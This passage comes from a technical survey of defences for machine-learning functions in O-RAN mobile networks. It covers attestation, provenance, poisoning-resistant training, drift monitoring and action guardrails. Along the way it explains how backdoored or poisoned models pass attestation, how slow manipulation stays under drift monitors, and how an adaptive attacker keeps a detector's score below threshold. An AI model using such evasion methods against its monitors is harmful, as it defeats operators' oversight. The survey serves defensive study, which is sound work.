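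Least privilege means giving each application only the permissions it needs. It stops a malicious xApp that only needs to read cell loads from overwriting them, but it doesn't stop an application whose job is to write data. An operator could allow such an application to add new records but not change the originals, so that others can compare its output with the raw reports. This takes more storage, and someone has to review the permissions whenever an application gains a new function.

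### Attesting applications

An application may also change after the operator has approved it. Attestation checks that running software still matches the approved version. The O-RAN Alliance's specifications recognise the risk of compromised xApps and rApps but define no procedure for checking them while they run. Alimohammadi, Şahin and colleagues (2026), in *rApp/xApp Attestation*, proposed one in September:

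1. The RIC sends the application a random number.
2. A small agent inside the application combines this number with the application's executable code and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the code changes.
3. The RIC computes the same hash from a trusted reference copy and compares the two.

The random number prevents the application from replaying an old answer. If the hashes differ, the RIC informs the SMO and can isolate the application, reduce its permissions or shut it down.

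The proposal assumes that the RIC platforms, their attestation modules and the reference copies can be trusted. It therefore does not protect against the supplier of the RIC's own software, who could make the check report any result.

Alimohammadi and colleagues built a prototype for a near-real-time RIC and tested it on one xApp of about 10 megabytes. They ran 50 rounds with each of four hash functions, and the average check took less than 40 milliseconds with every function. The checks run outside the control loop, so they do not directly delay decisions, but they use processing time. If 100 such xApps each took 40 milliseconds, one round of checks would take 4 seconds. They did not test several xApps at once, or any rApps.

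The prototype detected altered and newly injected code but missed changes outside the executable memory it measured. It does not measure writable memory because the contents change in normal operation. A model's parameters are usually stored as data, so this check would probably miss an altered model unless the operator also checked the model file. Another weakness is that the agent runs inside the application it checks. Security chips could provide a stronger basis for this check, but not all O-RAN hardware has them.

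Even perfect attestation cannot detect that unmodified software is receiving false measurements. Suppose two RICs run identical copies of the energy-saving function. One receives the true load of 30 percent and keeps the cell on, while the other receives a false load of zero and switches the cell off. Both copies still give the same correct answer to the same random number, because the hash does not depend on the load. A backdoored xApp also passes attestation if the backdoor was already there when the operator made the reference copy.

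### Independent measurements

Data provenance is a record of where a value came from and which programs have changed it. If a base station signs its reports and the RIC keeps the signatures, another application can detect that an xApp has overwritten a load value the station reported. The signature does not help detect a false load that the station itself reported. The provenance record would still help after an intrusion, because the operator could find that station's data, remove it and retrain the affected models. To do this, the operator has to keep the record long enough, and KT and SK Telecom did not keep their logs long enough.

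Detecting a false report from the station requires a second source that the attacker does not control. If the two values conflict, a third source can show which is false, as long as only one source reports a false value. As with the switches' counters, the comparison needs accurate timing and fails if the sources collude.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) studies a monitor that decides when to replace a learned controller with a safe, fixed one. The monitor can decide reliably only if it has enough trustworthy measurements. In a mathematical model of six cells, three counters that phones could not falsify were enough even if all six measurements derived from phones were false. With two such counters, the monitor tolerated only one or two false measurements, depending on where the counters were. The trusted counters are inside base stations, so the result does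 not cover compromised base stations.

### Filtering training data, and what it costs in energy

Filtering relies on false records looking different from genuine ones. Like robust aggregation in federated learning, it can miss small, mutually consistent changes and can discard genuine but unusual data.

Another approach limits the influence of false records without identifying them. One such method, Deep Partition Aggregation, splits the training data into parts, trains a model on each and lets the models vote, so each false record can influence only one model. If 15 models agree on an answer, an attacker has to change at least eight votes to win a majority for another. Losada and colleagues measured the method's energy use in August 2026.

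The researchers tested the method on ResNet-32, an image-recognition network, with the CIFAR-10 photographs. They poisoned between 5 and 40 percent of the data. With 15 partitions, accuracy stayed around 80 percent. The attack made the network misclassify fewer than 1 percent of the targeted images when 15 percent or less of the data was poisoned, but 28 percent when 40 percent was poisoned.

Even the lowest rate, 5 percent, is high for this method. It amounts to 2,500 of the 50,000 training images, or about 167 in each of the 15 partitions. Every model therefore learned from false data, and the protection depended on how well each model tolerated that data.

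Using 500 partitions instead of 15 took over 200 watt-hours more energy, an increase of more than 10 percent. Accuracy fell to about 50 percent, because each model had only a small share of the data to learn from. The amount of poisoned data had no clear effect on energy use.

The comparison covers two configurations of the same defence, so it does not show how much energy the defence adds to ordinary training. An extra 200 watt-hours is little energy for one model that an operator rarely retrains, though it would add up across thousands of models.

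An operator could adapt the method to performance reports by keeping all of one base station's records in the same partition. An intruder in that station could then corrupt only one of the 15 models. Losada and colleagues assign each record according to its content, which would spread the station's false records across all the partitions. However, grouping by station would mean each model learns from fewer places. Nobody appears to have tested this grouping on network data.

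### Whether adversarial training is worth the price

Adversarial training relies on future attacks resembling the examples a model was trained on. In Gajjar and colleagues' work, it only forced the attacker to make larger changes, and it cannot help when a false report is identical to a genuine one.

In 2025, Sanon, Sant and Schotten of DFKI, the German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence, considered which attacks are worth defending against. Their paper, *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks in 6G*, sorts published methods into four categories. They ran no experiments, so their ratings are judgements based on earlier literature.

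| Category | Methods | Reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | FGSM (the single gradient step described earlier), universal perturbations, JSMA, ATNs, GAP++ | Practical to carry out and able to disrupt functions such as resource allocation |
| Solvable | ZOO, UPSET and ANGRI, CG-ES | Existing measures can contain them, such as limits on queries |
| Unrealistic | DeepFool, DaST | Too little control over the result, or too expensive |
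| Impractical | L-BFGS, advGAN | Too much computation; L-BFGS also needs full access to the model |

The ratings are not entirely consistent. DeepFool is rated unrealistic partly because it needs access to the model, but FGSM needs access too and is rated realistic. The categories also leave out the attacker's position. Limiting queries might stop ZOO, which learns from repeated queries, but it would not stop Gajjar and colleagues' application, which only observes normal operation. Sanon and colleagues recommend secure aggregation against CG-ES, an attack on federated learning, but this would also hide a malicious site's update from the server.

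Their discussion of costs is more useful. They cite a calculation by Raff, Benaroch and Farris for a model that is 95 percent accurate when 1 percent of its inputs are attacks. If every attack succeeds, the model's overall accuracy is

0.95 × 0.99 = 94.05%

A robust model must be at least this accurate to be worth using, even if it costs nothing to train, so an operator would gain nothing from a defence that lowered accuracy by one percentage point.

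This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. If an error caused by an attack instead does ten times as much damage as an ordinary one, the undefended model's damage is 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.1495 per input. If the robust model has the same error rate e on attacked and normal inputs, its damage is 0.99e + 0.01 × 10e = 1.09e. The two models do equal damage when e is 13.7 percent, which means the robust model is 86.3 percent accurate. The choice between them depends heavily on how often attacks happen and how much harm they do, and operators have no record of confirmed attacks from which to estimate either.

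Sanon and colleagues also estimate that a robust model can cost 100 to 1,000 times as much as a conventional one. That estimate seems high for small network models. Gajjar and colleagues' adversarial training set for the interference xApp was only eight times as large as the clean set, although preparing the altered examples also took computation.

### Monitoring for drift

Monitoring for drift, a gradual change in a model's data or accuracy, can reveal that a newly retrained model performs much worse than the previous one. Perin and colleagues also suggest using a model's own uncertainty to flag inputs that may be manipulated or unlike its training data.

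An attacker who makes changes slowly can stay below the threshold. Suppose she lowers a cell's reported load by 1 percent every week. After 20 weeks the report is 18 percent too low, but a monitor that compares each week with the last never measures a change of more than 1 percent. Comparing with a fixed reference from 20 weeks earlier would expose the difference, but it would also flag genuine changes, such as a new housing estate or the summer holidays.

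When an operator retrains a model in response to drift, inputs that were meant to evade the old model can poison the new one, as with the phones that seemed to jump between cells. The operator should therefore check recent data against an independent source before retraining.

### False alarms across a whole network

A detector that looks accurate in a laboratory can overwhelm an operator. Suppose 1,000 cells each send one report a second, and the detector wrongly flags 0.1 percent of honest reports. The number of false alarms per day is

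1,000 × 86,400 × 0.001 = 86,400

This is one false alarm every second. If each took an engineer five minutes to investigate, the operator would need 900 engineers working eight-hour shifts every day. Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent, the lowest that Alimohammadi and colleagues measured for their detector of false reports, there would be 8,640 false alarms a day.

The operator could wait for several suspicious reports in a row, as in *Rogue Cell*. If it waited for three, there would be about one false alarm every 12 days, assuming false alarms were independent. In practice they are not, because a concert can make a cell's reports look unusual for hours. An attacker could also avoid the rule by sending an honest report after every two false ones.

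The right threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. Discarding one record does little harm if the next arrives a second later. Blocking the base station after every alarm would do far more harm than most of the attacks described here.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

An adaptive evaluation tests a defence against an attacker who knows how it works and tries to get around it. For a detector, the evasion problem gains one more condition:

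maximise L(f(x + d), y) over all changes d in D for which g(x + d) ≤ t

Here g is the detector's suspicion score and t is the alarm threshold. The attacker looks for the most damaging input that the detector will accept, and D still contains only the changes her position allows. The test's most useful result is how much damage she can do without raising an alarm, which a detection rate for attacks that ignore the detector does not measure.

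Alimohammadi and colleagues built an inspector that searches E2 messages for patterns from 100 known attacks. It found all the known attack patterns in the test messages. The researchers acknowledge that an adaptive attacker could write variants that match none of the patterns, so the test provides little evidence of how well the inspector would detect new attacks.

Some defences have been tested against attackers who adapt to them. In Zheng and Li's study, for example, malicious stations shrank their updates to pass the length check and then did far less damage. This is better evidence that a defence works than a high detection rate, although another attacker might find a more damaging update that also passes the check.

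A failed attack does not prove that a defence works, as Saini and colleagues found with neural receivers. So an adaptive evaluation needs several search methods and people trying to break the defence. This takes longer than replaying old attacks, and the operator has to repeat it when the model or the detector changes.

### Limits on actions, and a return to fixed rules

A hard limit restricts what a model can do, whatever its input. It works as long as the attacker cannot change the limit or bypass the software that enforces it. In energy saving, for example, a rule could forbid switching off the last cell that covers an area. The rule would still apply if the model had received false reports, been trained on poisoned data or contained a backdoor, because it does not depend on why the model made its decision.

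In the steering example, a false load drew 120 phones into one cell. The RIC can count its own handover commands, so it could allow no more than 20 net arrivals until the core's traffic counts show that the cell has room. The cell would then serve 220 phones instead of 320. The same limit would slow legitimate steering after a football match, when many phones need to move at once.

Sharma (2026), in *Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks*, proposes stricter checks for riskier actions. Each decision gets a score based on how many cells it affects, the kind of action, the service at risk, the model's autonomy, how easily engineers can reverse the action and whether it forms a suspicious pattern. In one example, an rApp wants to switch off a cell that provides emergency coverage:

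1 + 3 + (1.5 × 4) + 2 + 1 + (1.5 × 0) = 13

A score of 13 or more puts the action in the highest category. Because the action could affect emergency service, three independent validators must all agree. One approves because the cell has no load, but two object that no other cell provides emergency coverage there, so the system blocks the action. The two objections would still hold if an intruder had falsified the load data. For a cell with ordinary broadband, the score would be 10, and the action would need only one validator.

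These extra checks take too long for the near-real-time RIC, so Sharma proposes that it check only preset limits and pass doubtful actions to the non-real-time RIC. The proposal includes no implementation or measurements. It also contradicts itself on high-risk actions when suitable validators are unavailable. One passage requires referring the action to the operator, while another allows a simple check of limits, which would reward an attacker for disabling the validators.

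Other designs correct an unsafe action instead of blocking it. In *From Intents to Actions* (2026), a guardrail keeps a setting within a safe range and prevents rapid reversals, with very little computation. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first adjusts an action to satisfy fixed rules. If the result still threatens service, the system substitutes a decision known to be safe in similar conditions. False measurements could undermine this second step by making the conditions look different from what they are. The gate in *Agentic RDZ* (2026) does not use a language model, so instructions hidden in a log could not make it approve an action. The system also verifies the action with an independent measurement.

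When a model appears to be under attack, the operator can replace it with fixed rules. A rule that switches cells off at low load would fail in the same way as the model if it used the same false reports. A safer fallback is to keep every cell on and connect each phone to the cell with the strongest signal, but this uses more energy and makes cells more crowded. Al-Eryani points out that an attacker who can push the system close to its safety limit can trigger the fallback whenever she likes. The fallback prevents the worst outcome, but she can still use it to increase energy use and crowding.

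Restoring an earlier version of the model works only if that version predates the poisoning. Intruders remained in SK Telecom's network for more than three years, so an operator in that position might have no clean version left. It would then have to rely on fixed rules until it could train a new model on data it trusted.

### Protections by attacker position

Mayhoub and colleagues list spoofed E2 messages, compromised base-station units, infected phones and malicious applications among the threats to O-RAN data. The table also includes switches, edge servers and suppliers of finished models. A dash means the protection does little against that attacker.

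| Protection | Attacker on the E2 link | Phones | Base station, switch or edge server | Application on a RIC | Supplier of a finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption and authentication | Stops altered messages | – | – | – | – |
| Least privilege | – | – | – | Stops access beyond its role | Restricts the commands a backdoor can give |
| Attestation of applications | – | – | – | Detects code changed after approval | – |
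| Provenance and cross-checks | Reveal altered reports | Reveal reports that other equipment contradicts | Reveal reports that honest equipment contradicts | Reveal overwritten records | – |
| Filtering of training data | Removes obvious outliers | Removes obvious outliers | Removes obvious outliers | Removes obvious outliers | – |
| Adversarial training | Helps against small changes | Helps against small changes | Helps against small changes | Helps against small changes | – |
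| Monitoring for drift | Reveals sudden changes | Reveals sudden changes if enough phones take part | Reveals sudden changes | Reveals sudden changes | May reveal a backdoor once it is active |
| Action limits and fixed rules | Limit the damage | Limit the damage | Limit damage done through the model | Limit the damage if it cannot bypass them | Limit the damage |
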